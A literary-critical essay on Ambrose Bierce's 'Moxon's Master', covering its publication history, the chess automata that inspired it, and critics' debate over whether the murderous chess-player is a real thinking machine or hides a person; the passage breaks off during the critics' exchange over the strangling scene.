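# How critics and anthologists have read Ambrose Bierce's "Moxon's Master"

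## The story, its text and the chess machines behind it

"Moxon's Master" is a short story by the American journalist and satirist Ambrose Bierce (1842–c. 1914). Moxon, an inventor, believes that machines think. As his friend the narrator remembers it, he dies in the grip of an automaton he has just beaten at chess. An automaton is a machine built to move by itself, often in human shape. The *San Francisco Examiner* printed the story in 1899, before the word "robot" came into use about 1920 through a play by the Czech writer Karel Čapek.

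Most readers have taken "Moxon's Master" for an early robot story. In the 1980s and 1990s a few critics argued that the machine is a sham with a person inside it. The disagreement depends largely on which events the narrator saw, which he guessed at and which he heard from someone else.

### The plot

The text most people now read, reproduced in Standard Ebooks' *Moxon's Master*, comes from the collected edition of Bierce's works. The story opens in the middle of a conversation. On a stormy night, the unnamed narrator asks Moxon whether he seriously believes that a machine thinks. For some weeks Moxon has been slow to answer even simple questions, and he suffers from insomnia, so the narrator already half suspects that overwork has damaged his mind. After they argue over the dictionary definition of a machine, Moxon says that a machine thinks about the work it is doing. He defends this with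 examples from plants and crystals and with a philosophy in which all matter is alive.

A thumping from the adjoining workshop, which Moxon keeps closed to visitors, interrupts him. It sounds like an open hand beating on a table. He hurries in, and the narrator hears a scuffle, heavy breathing and a hoarse whisper of "Damn you!" Bierce does not say whose voice it is. Moxon comes back with four parallel scratches bleeding on his left cheek and explains that a machine "lost its temper and cut up rough." The narrator suggests trimming its nails, and later asks whom Moxon has in there. Moxon laughs and says there is nobody; he had left a machine running with nothing to act upon. The narrator leaves, hoping the machine will have "her gloves on" next time.

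So far the narrator has seen some scratches and heard a struggle. He has only Moxon's word that there is a machine. He is guessing that a person is hidden, and he implies that the person is a woman only through the pronoun in his joke.

The narrator walks off toward town in the rain and sees a single lit window behind him, the workshop's. One of Moxon's last remarks, "Consciousness is the creature of Rhythm," keeps running through his head until it strikes him as a revelation. He compares himself to Saul of Tarsus, and before he knows it he is back at Moxon's door. He cannot find the bell, so he tries the knob and climbs to the room he had left, which is now dark. Nobody answers his knock at the workshop door, and he blames the noise of the storm. Moxon has only ever admitted one other person to the workshop, a silent metalworker named Haley, but the narrator opens the door anyway.

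Moxon sits facing him at a small table, playing chess by the light of one candle. The opponent has its back to the door. The narrator takes it for a man, five feet tall at most and built like a gorilla, with tangled black hair, a crimson fez and a belted crimson tunic. It sits on what looks like a box, its legs out of view, and moves the pieces with a right hand that seems too long. Moxon plays fast and hardly looks at the board. The figure replies with a slow, uniform movement of the arm that the narrator finds somewhat theatrical. Two or three times it inclines its head, and each time Moxon shifts his king. The narrator concludes from this that the stranger cannot speak, and then that it is a machine. He remembers Moxon once mentioning that he had invented a chess-player, but the narrator had not understood that it already existed. He then wonders whether all of Moxon's philosophical talk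 that evening was only patter to prepare him for a show.

The narrator is about to leave in disgust when the figure shrugs, as if irritated, and a moment later strikes the table with its fist. Moxon pushes his chair back. Soon he pounces on a piece, calls "checkmate!" and steps behind the chair. A whirring of wheels, apparently from inside the figure, grows louder. The figure begins to shake, then springs up and lunges across the table at Moxon's throat. The table goes over and the candle goes out. In the dark the narrator hears Moxon choking and starts toward him, when a blinding white light fills the room. He sees Moxon on the floor with iron hands round his neck and, above him, a painted face with an expression of tranquil thought. Then the narrator loses consciousness.

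That flash gives the narrator his only view of the thing's face. Before then he had seen it only from behind, by the light of one candle, when he was soaked and in a state of exaltation. He also admits to knowing little of chess, so he cannot judge the quality of the play, and he relies on Moxon's word for the checkmate. He does not see Moxon die. The painted face and iron hands are good evidence that the figure was manufactured, but they do not show what was moving it.

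Three days later the narrator wakes in a hospital with Haley at his bedside, and from then on he depends on what Haley tells him. Haley says that he carried the narrator out of Moxon's burning house, that nobody knows how the narrator came to be there, and that Moxon, or "what was left of him," was buried the day before. He calls the origin of the fire a bit mysterious and suggests lightning. That is reasonable, since the narrator had heard thunder and the candle had gone out before the flash, but it is still only Haley's guess. The narrator then asks whether Haley also rescued the automaton that murdered its inventor. Haley looks away for a long time before he asks, "Do you know that?" The narrator replies that he saw it done, and Haley neither confirms nor denies it.

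Bierce ends the story with the narrator remarking that all this was many years ago and that today he would answer less confidently, though he gives no reason. Near the beginning, the narrator also recalls taking Moxon's belief in thinking machines for a sign of mental trouble, and adds that he might now think differently. The two remarks are an odd pair, because with age he has grown more patient with Moxon's theory but less sure of the one event that seemed to support it.

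### Dates, titles and texts

According to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Bierce, Ambrose*, the *Examiner* ran the story on 16 April 1899 under the title "A Night at Moxon's". The bibliographic site Author Wars, in its entry *A Night at Moxon's*, lists "Moxon's Master" as a variant title from 1910. Critics have built arguments on the word "master", which was not in the title the newspaper's readers saw.

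The story got its new title when it appeared in the third volume of Bierce's *Collected Works*, an enlarged *Can Such Things Be?*. The Neale Publishing Company published the twelve volumes of the *Collected Works* between 1909 and 1912. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction dates the third volume to 1909. Author Wars' *Can Such Things Be?* dates it to 1910, notes that the earliest copy in the WorldCat library catalogue bears that date, and suggests that 1909 may be the year of copyright. The 1918 reprint of Bierce's *Can Such Things Be?* supports this, since it carries the line "Copyright, 1909" above Neale's name. The volume was therefore probably copyrighted in 1909 and published in 1910.

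The copyright line probably also explains a recurring mistake in the criticism. Two articles in the journal *Science Fiction Studies*, *Who Was Really Moxon's Master?* by the Viennese critic Franz Rottensteiner (1988) and *The Meaning of "Moxon's Master"* by Daniel Canty (1996), date the story to 1909, ten years too late. The mistake doesn't affect their accounts of the plot, but it places a newspaper story of the 1890s in the last years of Bierce's career.

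Some booksellers instead date the story too early. Buscalibre, an online shop, gives 1893 as the year of first publication, probably because Cassell of New York published an earlier collection, also titled *Can Such Things Be?*, that year. Author Wars warns in its record of the Project Gutenberg edition that the later collection differs significantly from the 1893 one.

The title is the only established difference between the newspaper and book versions. Standard Ebooks' *Can Such Things Be?* describes Bierce as revising his stories for each new edition, so he probably changed some of the wording too, but it doesn't show what he changed. The modern scholarly text is in *The Short Fiction of Ambrose Bierce, Volume III* (University of Tennessee Press, 2006), whose editors consulted manuscripts and early printings and included a selection of textual variants. An appendix prints separate variant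 texts of eleven pieces. Open Library's record of the volume does not list "Moxon's Master" among them, which suggests that the *Examiner* did not run a radically different story. There may still be smaller differences, and some of the disputed readings depend on a phrase or a single pronoun, so a critic who relies on such details would need to check them against the newspaper.

The 1910 volume also placed the story among tales mostly of ghosts and unexplained deaths. The opening story, "The Death of Halpin Frayser", includes a strangling, as "Moxon's Master" does. Frayser dreams that the walking corpse of his mother seizes him by the throat. He watches his body fight back without his mind's control, and Bierce calls the body a "breathing mechanism" and then an "automaton". Bierce was evidently willing to use "automaton" for flesh that moves with no will directing it, as well as for clockwork.

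### The Turk, Poe and Ajeeb

A chess-playing figure in Eastern dress was an old and notorious idea by 1899. Wolfgang von Kempelen, an official at the Habsburg court in Vienna, had built the original, called the Turk, around 1770. It was a life-sized wooden man in a turban and robes, seated behind a large cabinet with a chessboard on top. Before each game Kempelen opened the cabinet's doors one after another to show spectators the machinery. After Kempelen died in 1804, the showman Johann Mälzel bought the Turk and toured Europe and then the United States with it, which is why American writers speak of "Maelzel's Chess-Player".

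The Turk was what Canty calls a false automaton, a device that its owner presents as self-acting while a person secretly works it. He applies the term to Moxon's machine too. Library of America, which reprinted Bierce's story online with a historical note, explains the trick, drawing on the Museum of Hoaxes. A strong chess player, an adult of ordinary size, sat inside the cabinet on a rolling seat. When the exhibitor opened one door, the player slid away behind panels, then slid back before the next was opened, so no one saw the part he occupied. Once the doors were shut, magnets in the chessmen let him tell from below which piece had moved. He replied by moving one end of a pantograph, a linkage of jointed rods that made the wooden arm above copy his motion over the real board. Most of the visible gears served only to distract viewers and make the noises that people expected of a machine.

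Spectators suspected that the Turk concealed a child, a dwarf or an amputee, or that it was operated by some kind of remote control. Edgar Allan Poe saw it in Richmond, Virginia, in 1835 and published "Maelzel's Chess-Player" the next year. One of his arguments was that the Turk must have a fallible human being inside because it sometimes lost. A pure machine, he wrote, "would always win," because anyone who found the principle by which a machine could play chess would only have to extend it to make the machine win a game, and extend it further to make it win every game.

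Poe's conclusion was right, but this argument for it was poor. A machine can follow its rules without error and still lose if the rules are not good enough, and building one that plays perfectly may be much harder than building one that plays. Library of America's note faults him for overconfidence on this point. His argument still complicates Bierce's story because Moxon's machine loses. A reader who accepted Poe's test would have to conclude from the checkmate alone that somebody was inside. Without that test, the result of the game doesn't show whether anyone was.

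Poe also got the hiding place wrong, but his mistake fits Bierce's story. He thought the player climbed into the body of the figure and watched the board through gauze in its chest. Moxon's chess-player has only a small table in front of it, not a great cabinet, so a concealed person would have to sit inside the figure, much as Poe imagined, perhaps with their legs in the box beneath. Other details are closer to the real Turk. Kempelen's figure nodded to announce check, and when Moxon's opponent nods, Moxon moves his king out of the way. But Moxon's machine plays with its right arm, whereas the Turk used its left. Canty calls the machine "turbaned," which fits the Turk, but Bierce gives it a fez. Bierce names neither Poe nor Mälzel in the story, but the resemblance is strong enough that Rottensteiner and Canty both take the connection for granted.

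The English mathematician Charles Babbage played the Turk twice and lost both games. He was sure that it was a fraud, but he began to wonder whether a machine could really play chess, and soon afterwards he published the first designs for his Difference Engine, an automatic calculating machine. In his 1864 autobiography he still predicted machines that would play games. A reader of the *Examiner* could therefore have known the chess automaton both as a famous swindle and as a machine that a respected scientist expected to be built.

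The Turk was long gone when Bierce wrote "Moxon's Master". Henry Ridgely Evans (1939), in *Edgar Allan Poe and Baron von Kempelen's Chess-Playing Automaton*, describes it in 1840, standing under dust in a side room of a Philadelphia museum, where it spent fourteen years almost unnoticed before a fire destroyed it in 1854. But one of its successors, Ajeeb, was still on show at the Eden Musée, a waxworks and amusement hall in New York. Ajeeb was also a false automaton in the form of a seated figure in Eastern costume, and it played anyone who challenged it. Harry Nelson Pillsbury, then the strongest player in the United States, was one of the men who worked it from inside in those years. No machine could play even part of a chess game by itself until 1912, when the Spanish engineer Leonardo Torres Quevedo built one that played the endgame of king and rook against king.

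## Readings in which the machine is real: horror, rage and a thinking machine

No machine could have played Moxon's game in 1899, but most readers have accepted that the one in the story is real. Rottensteiner argued against this literal reading in 1988, but he described it as the common one, in which the story is "a simple tale of a robot murdering its creator." The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction, in its entry on Bierce, classes the story as an early robot tale but says only that the automaton "apparently" causes the scientist's death.

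Readers who accept that the machine is real differ on why it kills. Some treat it as a monster, some think it is angry at losing, and others take it as evidence that Moxon was right about matter and mind. A reader can hold more than one of these views. Anger presumably requires some sort of mind, but a monster can frighten people without one.

### Horror

Bierce put the story among his supernatural tales, and later editors often grouped it with supernatural and horror stories too. It appears in the 1920 collection *Famous Psychic Stories*, and Author Wars lists it in Edmund Crispin's *Best Tales of Terror 2* (1965). Everett F. Bleiler placed it second in *Ghost and Horror Stories of Ambrose Bierce* (1964), after "The Death of Halpin Frayser", though in 1985 he argued that the machine is a fake. Dover, which published Bleiler's selection, used the story again in *The Moonlit Road and Other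 Ghost and Horror Stories* (1998). Bleiler also included "The Damned Thing", in which Bierce gives a scientific explanation for an invisible monster, so Bleiler evidently thought a horror story could contain some science.

The fear starts with sounds from the workshop, and the narrator doesn't see what makes them until he returns to the house. He dislikes leaving Moxon alone with somebody "unfriendly, perhaps malign." Outside, the lit window has "a mysterious and fateful meaning" for him, and at the workshop door he senses an "imminent tragedy" without knowing why. These warnings are rather heavy-handed. The narrator is telling the story years after Moxon's death, so hindsight may have shaped his forebodings.

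Bierce gets a better effect from the chess game, where he reverses the cause of the unease partway through. At first the narrator thinks the player is a man and shudders at his slow, mechanical movements. Once he has decided that the player is a machine, its shrug startles him because it looks human. Bierce also changes the player's pronoun from "he" to "it" when the narrator recognises an automaton.

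Writers had been frightening readers with automata for decades before "Moxon's Master". The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Automata* traces the sinister kind from E. T. A. Hoffmann's stories of the 1810s, in which artificial figures seem to be the Devil's work and draw people into madness, through Herman Melville's "The Bell-Tower" (1855) to Jerome K. Jerome's "The Dancing Partner" (1893). Melville's mechanical bell-ringer kills its maker because he is standing in front of the bell when it strikes. Jerome's clockwork dancer whirls a girl to death because nobody can stop it. Neither machine kills on purpose, and a reader could see Moxon as another victim of clockwork and ignore his philosophy.

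The horror publisher Oldstyle Tales (2019) describes Bierce as a bridge between Poe and H. P. Lovecraft, and treats the gore in his fiction as an attack on human failings such as selfishness and hypocrisy. Moxon isn't obviously guilty of either. Pride would fit him better, and the narrator shares it. On the road the narrator exults in "a new pride of reason," and soon afterwards he sees Moxon, who inspired that pride, being strangled.

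The horror reading doesn't easily explain why so much of the story is argument. Moxon's talk fills most of the first half, and Bierce didn't need to cite philosophers to make a mechanical strangler frightening. The scholar M. E. Grenander argues that terror in Bierce turns on a character's mistaken belief. That account would give the talk a larger role in the story, but most of the critics who have used it deny that the machine is real.

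### Rage at losing

In his plot summary, Canty writes that the automaton "seems enraged" at Moxon's winning move. Canty doesn't believe the machine is real, so he is describing how the scene looks. Moxon is the first to suggest that it has feelings, when he says that it lost its temper. Later he says that he left it running with nothing to act upon, which sounds more like an engine racing without a load. "Temper" could cover both explanations, because it also names a quality that steel loses when overheated.

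The figure shows signs of emotion before the checkmate. It shrugs "as if it were irritated" and then strikes the table. If it is angry about losing, it must have foreseen the loss, which would be decent evidence of thought. But the narrator doesn't understand the position and can't say what prompted the gestures. Until then the machine has apparently been giving check, so it may have been ahead. It could have been impatient with Moxon, who seems to be moving whichever piece is handiest. Moxon could also have built the gestures in, as he presumably built in the nod, but then it is odd that the blow on the table startles him more than it startles the narrator.

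After the checkmate, the narrator mostly describes a mechanical fault. The whirring of wheels gives him the impression of "a disordered mechanism" that has escaped some controlling part. He compares it to a pawl, the catch that stops a ratchet-wheel from running backwards, slipping out of the wheel's teeth. If a pawl slips while a spring is wound up, the spring can unwind all at once. The shaking that follows reminds him of palsy and ague, illnesses that make people tremble whether or not they are angry.

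The attack looks aimed. A broken machine would explain everything before the lunge, and a runaway spring might throw the figure across the table. But it would take remarkable luck for both hands to close round the throat of a man trying to throw himself backwards, and then to keep hold of him on the floor.

Moxon also seems to expect it. He stands up as soon as he has called checkmate and puts the chair between himself and the machine. An inventor might do this because he knows that his machine hates to lose, or because he knows that it tends to go wrong at the end of a game.

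The machine's painted face can't show whether it felt rage, because it would look thoughtful whatever the machine felt. If Bierce meant anything by the expression, it is slight evidence against rage. The narrator compares it to the look of someone solving a chess problem, and an unsentimental reader might suppose that the machine's solution is to kill the other player.

The fault and the anger could be the same event. The narrator calls the action of the failed part "repressive and regulating," a phrase that could also describe a person's self-control. On this view, the machine loses its temper when the part that normally restrains it fails. This is probably the best version of the rage reading because it explains both the attack and the shrug, though it still assumes that a clockwork figure can have a temper.

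The narrator has just dismissed the machine's chess as a possible trick, but its shrug startles him because it is "so entirely human". In *Robots in Science Fiction*, a lecture on robot stories from Čapek's play onwards, Endersby (2022) treats emotion, more than reason, as the defining human quality. Bierce's narrator reacts in much the same way two decades before Čapek.

### Moxon's argument for thinking machines

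Moxon starts from a dictionary definition of a machine as any instrument or organization that applies power effectively or produces a desired effect. A man fits this definition and thinks, so at least one kind of machine thinks. The reasoning is valid, but it proves only that being a machine doesn't prevent a thing from thinking. The narrator had asked about things that people make and control. When he complains, Moxon drops the definition and states his belief that a machine thinks "about the work that it is doing." This claim is fairly limited, since it would have a chess machine think about chess and perhaps about nothing else.

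The narrator asks what a machine could think with, since it has no brain. Moxon answers by describing how plants behave. He once set a stake in the ground a yard from a young climbing vine, and the vine grew toward it. Each time the vine had nearly reached the stake, he moved it, and the vine changed direction. After several moves the vine gave up, "as if discouraged," and climbed a tree farther off. He adds a horticulturist's story about a eucalyptus root that followed an old drain until a stone wall blocked the way. The root crept along the wall to a gap, passed through, came back along the other side and re-entered the drain. Moxon says such behavior proves that plants think.

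If Moxon's reports are accurate, they show that a plant can reach a goal by a different route when something gets in the way, but not that it is aware of the goal. A root that grows faster where the soil is damp will find its way round a wall without any awareness of the drain beyond it. The eucalyptus example is also selective, because the tree sends out many roots and the horticulturist remembered the one that got through. The vine is a better case, since Moxon ran something like an experiment and repeated it. Even so, a growing shoot could respond to light or touch without experiencing anything. Moxon never gives a reason to think that only an aware thing could behave purposefully, and his argument needs one.

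The rage reading has the same difficulty. Moxon's vine acts "as if discouraged," and the narrator's automaton shrugs "as if it were irritated." A reader who won't infer disappointment from the vine's behavior needs another reason to infer irritation from the shrug. The shrug's resemblance to a human gesture may be such a reason, but Moxon designed the figure to look human.

The narrator then objects that machines consist of metal and dead wood. Moxon replies with the example of crystals. He says people call it reason when soldiers form lines and instinct when geese fly in a V, but have no word for it when atoms in a solution arrange themselves into perfect shapes or frozen moisture forms a snowflake. He attributes this to "intelligent cooperation" among the parts.

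Crystals are Moxon's weakest evidence, although he needs them for his largest conclusion. Unlike soldiers, who can understand an order and disobey it, atoms settle into a regular pattern because of the forces between them, and nothing in the solution has to know the pattern. Nor does a crystal find its way round obstacles as the vine and the root do. Moxon relies on the narrator's ignorance when he asks how else anyone could explain crystals. The question was more persuasive in 1899 than it is now, because physicists had no direct evidence of how atoms are arranged in crystals until the X-ray experiments of 1912.

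The noise from the workshop interrupts the conversation here. When Moxon comes back, he says outright that all matter is alive and that every atom is "a living, feeling, conscious being." He adds that matter picks up some of a man's intelligence and purpose when the man shapes it into a tool, and more if the machine and its work are complex. This would explain why a chess-playing machine is more intelligent than a fire-poker, but Moxon doesn't say how the transfer happens. If the automaton took its purposes from him, its violence might have come from him as well, an implication he doesn't mention.

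### Spencer, Mill and Lewes

Moxon draws support from Herbert Spencer, the English philosopher who tried to bring biology, psychology and society under one theory of evolution. Library of America identifies the source as Spencer's *The Principles of Biology* (1864–67), which defines life as a definite combination of varied changes, some simultaneous and some successive, "in correspondence with external coexistences and sequences." In other words, a living thing keeps changing inside in ways that correspond to what is happening around it. Moxon says that all of this applies to a machine, and concludes that a machine in operation is alive.

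Some machines do fit Spencer's definition of life. A steam engine with a governor adjusts its valve as the load changes, and a chess machine would have to respond to each move. But a reader might just as well conclude that the definition is too broad. Even if it is right, it shows only that the machine is alive, and Moxon set out to show that it thinks. He still needs his claim about plants to get from life to thought.

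The narrator objects that Spencer defines life without giving its cause. Moxon answers that no definition can do more, and cites John Stuart Mill as saying that we know a cause only as something that comes before and an effect only as something that follows. (Library of America traces the allusion to Mill's *A System of Logic* of 1843.) Moxon then jokes that a person who had seen many rabbits chased by dogs, and had never seen either animal otherwise, would think that the rabbit caused the dog. The joke undercuts his argument by showing how badly regular sequence can mislead. Mill avoided this problem by requiring that the effect follow the cause unconditionally, a condition Moxon leaves out. Under that condition, night doesn't count as the cause of day, even though it always comes before day.

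The third philosopher is George Henry Lewes, whom the narrator quotes while walking in the rain. The line, about the "endless variety and excitement of philosophic thought," comes from Lewes's *The History of Philosophy from Thales to Comte* (1867). The narrator repeats it bitterly once he suspects that Moxon has been preparing him for a trick. Lewes was an odd choice for a man enraptured by a metaphysical idea, because Lewes wrote his history to show that metaphysics never makes progress.

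### Two theories of mind

Moxon's last argument is the sentence "Consciousness is the creature of Rhythm," where "creature" means a thing created. Moxon gives no reasons for it, but the narrator supplies them on the road, reasoning that everything is conscious because everything moves and all motion is rhythmic. Spencer had argued in *First Principles* (1862) that all motion is rhythmic, so the narrator's premise was familiar. His conclusion needs more support, because rhythm might be necessary for consciousness without being enough to produce it.

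Canty calls Moxon a believer in panpsychism, the doctrine that mind is present in all matter. The label fits most of what Moxon says, and the crystals and the sentient atoms fit nothing else so well. The sentence about rhythm suggests emergent mind, which arises from the activity of parts that have no mind of their own. These are different claims. If every atom is conscious already, rhythm isn't needed to create consciousness. If rhythm creates it, an atom has no mind until it takes part in the right kind of motion. (Lewes, as it happens, gave the word "emergent" its philosophical sense in the 1870s, though nothing in the story shows that Bierce had this in mind.)

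Moxon's claims conflict over whether a machine that is switched off is still conscious. He says that no matter is dead, which implies that the iron in a stopped automaton still feels. But in his version of Spencer's definition of life, a machine is alive only "when in operation," and his remark about rhythm also seems to make its mind depend on its running. The narrator obscures this conflict by treating all motion as rhythmic, so that everything is conscious on either view.

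The emergent reading fits the automaton better. Moxon says the sentence about rhythm right after blaming the scuffle on a machine he left running. He may mean that the running itself made the machine conscious, and that it grew violent because it had no work to think about. Before the killing, too, the narrator hears the wheels first, and the figure starts to move as they grow louder. But a mindless machine would make the same noise, so the passage can illustrate Moxon's theory without giving much evidence for it. The narrator doesn't make the connection himself, because when he sees the figure he forgets about rhythm and starts looking for the trick.

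### Was it the first story about a thinking machine?

S. T. Joshi, who edited Library of America's volume of Bierce, ranks "Moxon's Master" among the earliest stories that really address artificial intelligence. The publisher's web page *Ambrose Bierce (1842–1914?)* goes further, calling it almost certainly the first story to suggest that AI could become sinister.

The stronger claim is wrong unless it excludes Samuel Butler's satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872). Butler's traveller visits a country whose people have destroyed their advanced machines, and he translates *The Book of the Machines*, the treatise that persuaded them to do so. Its writer warns of "the ultimate development of mechanical consciousness." He fears how quickly machines are changing rather than any existing machine. He doubts that people could ever safely rely on a machine's moral sense, and he recommends destroying the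 most advanced machines while there is still time.

Butler also anticipates much of Moxon's case. His author defines a machine as merely a "device," which lets him count an eggshell as one. He asks whether a fly-eating plant must be unaware of what it is doing just because it has no brain, and he describes a potato in a dark cellar sending its shoots toward the window. He sets out the choice between the two theories of mind more clearly than Moxon does. If actions that seem mechanical already contain some consciousness, he writes, then the higher machines have the germs of it. If they don't, then humans descended from things that had no consciousness, and conscious machines could descend from unconscious ones.

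Bierce moved to England in 1872, so he could easily have come across the novel. His narrator calls Moxon his "instructor in mechanical consciousness," which is Butler's phrase. That may be a coincidence, and plants were an obvious example for anyone arguing about minds without brains.

Butler had been thinking about machines as a form of life since at least 1863, when he published an article in a New Zealand newspaper. In the text at Darwin Online, he looks for rudimentary organs in machines as a naturalist would in animals, and compares how watches and vertebrates have shrunk. He reused the watch in *Erewhon*. But the article isn't fiction, and no machine acts in the novel. In Bierce's story a machine loses a game and kills a man, so Joshi's more cautious judgement still holds.

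The literal reading also remains plausible when the story is compared with most older automaton stories. The *Robots* entry in The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction describes the automata of early fiction as either hoaxes or the Devil's work, and dates the first machines with agency of their own to the early twentieth century, starting with two comedies of 1903. The entry doesn't mention Bierce, but a literal reading of "Moxon's Master" would move that date back by four years. The encyclopedia isn't consistent about the story. Its entry on Bierce calls it a robot tale, while its entry on automata, which defines them as "never conscious," includes it among its examples.

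HiLobrow's *Radium-Age Robots* makes a similar claim for Tiktok, the copper man in L. Frank Baum's *Ozma of Oz* (1907), calling him one of the earliest cases of true machine intelligence in fiction. Bierce's story appeared eight years earlier. Baum is much less ambiguous, because Tiktok is described on a printed card he carries as thinking, speaking, acting and doing everything except live, whereas Moxon argues that a machine is alive while it is running.

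Bierce's claim to priority depends on the machine in the workshop being real. If someone is sitting inside it, the story belongs with hoax tales such as "Mosco's Automaton", which *Chambers's Journal* published in 1869 and *Flying Cars and Food Pills* reprints. In that story, a conjurer exhibits a wooden man that answers questions by nodding, until an old man in the audience recognises it as his son Bill.

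## Readings in which a person is hidden in the machine

Bleiler argued in *Who Was "Moxon's Master"?* (*Extrapolation*, fall 1985) that a woman hidden inside the chess-player strangles Moxon. Rottensteiner and Canty agreed with him that the machine is a sham but disagreed about the woman. The three critics debated the hidden person's identity in the correspondence pages of *Science Fiction Studies* from 1988 to 1997.

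All of them hold some form of the view that a person is hidden in the machine and the narrator is deceived. Their readings therefore depend on an unreliable narrator, one whose account the reader has reason to doubt.

### Terror and mistaken belief

On the first page of his essay, Bleiler quotes a general remark by M. E. Grenander about Bierce's tales, which Rottensteiner quotes again in his reply. She writes that a character's terror rests on a wrong idea of what is happening, so everything the character then feels and senses is wrong too. The horror, in her account, comes from the reader seeing how badly these reactions fit the facts. In "The Man and the Snake," for example, a man dies of terror under the gaze of a snake in his bedroom, and the snake turns out to be stuffed, with shoe buttons for eyes.

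If "Moxon's Master" follows the same pattern, the narrator is terrified by a fake automaton. But Bierce reveals the shoe buttons in the last line of the snake story, whereas he never shows what is inside the chess-player, so the reader can't see the mismatch that Grenander's kind of horror depends on. Her description also doesn't fit every Bierce tale, since the invisible monster in "The Damned Thing" is real. Her remark is a good reason to suspect the narrator, but it can't prove him wrong.

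Rottensteiner compared the readings by counting the narrator's mistakes. The narrator first suspects that Moxon is hiding a woman, then decides that he has seen a machine. On the literal reading only his second belief is correct, and on Bleiler's only the first is. Rottensteiner preferred a solution in which both are wrong, because it makes the story symmetrical. This is an argument about which version would make the better story, and Bierce may not have written that version.

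### Three solutions

In Bleiler's version, Moxon's mistress is waiting in the workshop while Moxon and the narrator talk, and she scratches Moxon's face. Later she works the chess-player from inside and kills Moxon with its powerful mechanical hands in a lovers' quarrel. Bleiler found sexual hints throughout the conversation. He called Moxon's examples from plant life frankly sexual, and when Moxon moved on to crystals and snowflakes, he wondered in a parenthesis whether the woman was pregnant. According to Canty, Bleiler also took the machine left running with nothing to act upon as a reference to interrupted sex. Canty adds that the woman was jealous of the narrator, but Bleiler denied in *Remastering Moxon* (1997) that he had said so. He guessed that she was tired of listening to Moxon and wanted the visitor to go home.

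In March 1988, Rottensteiner argued instead that Haley is hidden in the machine. In this reading, Haley is Moxon's lover as well as his workman, and he listens through the door while Moxon courts the narrator in disguised language. He strangles Moxon out of jealousy and burns the house to destroy the evidence. The narrator is half in love with Moxon without knowing it, which is why he asks whom Moxon has in the workshop and later comes back through the rain to a man he now calls his "master and guide."

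Some of the evidence for the courtship is very thin. Rottensteiner thinks Moxon's soldiers in formation suggest homosexuality, but Moxon pairs them with geese flying in a V, and his subject is order. Bleiler's reply, *More on "Moxon's Master"* (November 1988), adds that nothing in Bierce's Civil War fiction hints at such an association and that Bierce himself would have been violently hostile to it. Rottensteiner answered in the same issue that he was making no guess about Bierce's feelings. In a footnote to his first piece, he had already offered a version without sex, in which Haley is a pupil who fears that Moxon is about to prefer another pupil. This version is easier to accept because the narrator does return as a disciple.

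In November 1996, Canty proposed a reading in which nobody commits murder. Haley is in the machine, but he and Moxon are acting. Moxon wants to convince the narrator that machines think, so he stages a game in which the machine appears to lose its temper and attack him. Lightning strikes during the performance. Moxon dies from the bolt or in the fire, and Haley climbs out and rescues the narrator. Canty explains the earlier noises as Haley objecting to the scheme.

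Canty's solution makes good use of the odd details in the chess scene. Moxon scarcely looks at the board, his opponent moves theatrically, and the only spectator knows little about chess. The lit window and the unlocked doors could be invitations. Canty also accounts for the sentence about rhythm, which repeats in the narrator's head until he walks back to the house like a machine following instructions. The narrator himself suspects a trick at one point. Canty ends by reading the lightning as God's punishment for Moxon's belief that creation is one enormous machine, an odd moral for the author of *The Devil's Dictionary*.

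| | Bleiler | Rottensteiner | Canty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is inside? | Moxon's mistress | Haley | Haley |
| Who or what kills Moxon? | The mistress | Haley, out of jealousy | Lightning or the fire |
| What starts the fire? | Apparently lightning | Haley | Lightning |
| Why does Haley visit the hospital? | He fears what the narrator may say about him or someone else | He wants to learn what the witness knows | He is the surviving hoaxer and has rescued their victim |
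| Strongest objection | Nobody sees or hears a woman | Haley saves the only witness | Moxon appears to be really strangled |

### The scratches

Bleiler's main evidence for a woman is the four parallel scratches on Moxon's cheek and the narrator's joke about gloves. Bleiler argued that Americans around 1900 assumed, rightly or wrongly, that men punched and women scratched. According to Canty, the 1985 essay argues that the gloves also suggest a woman, because etiquette manuals told women to keep their gloves on in front of strangers, but a woman alone with her lover could ignore the rule.

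Rottensteiner agreed that the scratches suggest a woman, but argued that this can hardly be the story's secret, because the narrator infers it at once and jokes about it. It looks more like a false trail. Bleiler could answer that Bierce let the narrator say the truth early and then frightened him out of believing it. But any four fingertips would leave four parallel scratches, so these could come from a woman, Haley or an iron hand. The narrator's joke isn't further evidence of a woman, because he is only guessing.

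The figure's appearance does little to settle whether the hidden player is a man or a woman. It is five feet tall at most, which might suit a small woman, but it has enormous shoulders, and a costume could account for both the breadth and the painted face. Rottensteiner pointed out that a woman would need some mechanism to give her the strength to strangle Moxon, whereas a man would not. Bleiler supplied such a mechanism, which would have to be precise enough to pick up a chessman and strong enough to hold a struggling man by the throat. Either player would also need something to make the whirring of wheels, though a fake automaton would probably have noisy machinery for show.

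### Was the narrator drunk?

Bleiler thought that the two men had been drinking and that the narrator was drunk by the time he saw the chess game, although Bierce never mentions a drink. In the 1985 essay he relied partly on the narrator's manners, especially his rudeness in asking Moxon whom he had in the workshop. Bleiler set out the case more fully in his 1988 reply. The narrator's restraint slips, his coordination gets worse, and once outside he becomes wildly enthusiastic about ideas he had just been resisting. Bleiler ruled out a psychotic episode, and found that alcohol fit the symptoms well but opium, morphine, hashish and nitrous oxide did not. He thought Bierce left the drinking out as part of his method, which is to record speech, small actions and the narrator's state of mind and let the reader infer the causes.

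This method makes the theory hard to test, because the story's silence about alcohol is treated as evidence for it. Bierce also gives other causes for the narrator's behaviour. The narrator is too excited to find the bell, and he is groping about on a dark, stormy night. He asks his rude question after hearing a fight and seeing blood on his friend's face, and most sober people would then want to know who was in the next room.

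Rottensteiner answered that people fall in love, or take up half-scientific beliefs, without drinking. He saw the walk in the rain as a believable account of a conversion, and the narrator's comparison of himself with Saul of Tarsus supports this reading. In his first piece, however, Rottensteiner had allowed that alcohol might have been involved, and that the narrator might have passed out from drink as well as from shock.

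The hidden-person reading doesn't require the narrator to be drunk, though drunkenness would explain his credulity. A sober man could mistake a costumed player for a machine in such poor light, especially after an evening of talk about machines that think.

### The strangling and the dark

Bleiler answered Canty in March 1997 with two objections based on the scene of the killing. First, when the white light fills the room, Moxon has "his eyes protruding, his mouth wide open, and his tongue thrust out." Bleiler wrote that an actor can manage the mouth and the tongue, but he questioned whether an actor can make his eyes protrude at will, adding, "I can't." Second, the candle has gone out by then, so the performers would be miming a murder in total darkness for a spectator who sees it only because of an unexpected flash of lightning.

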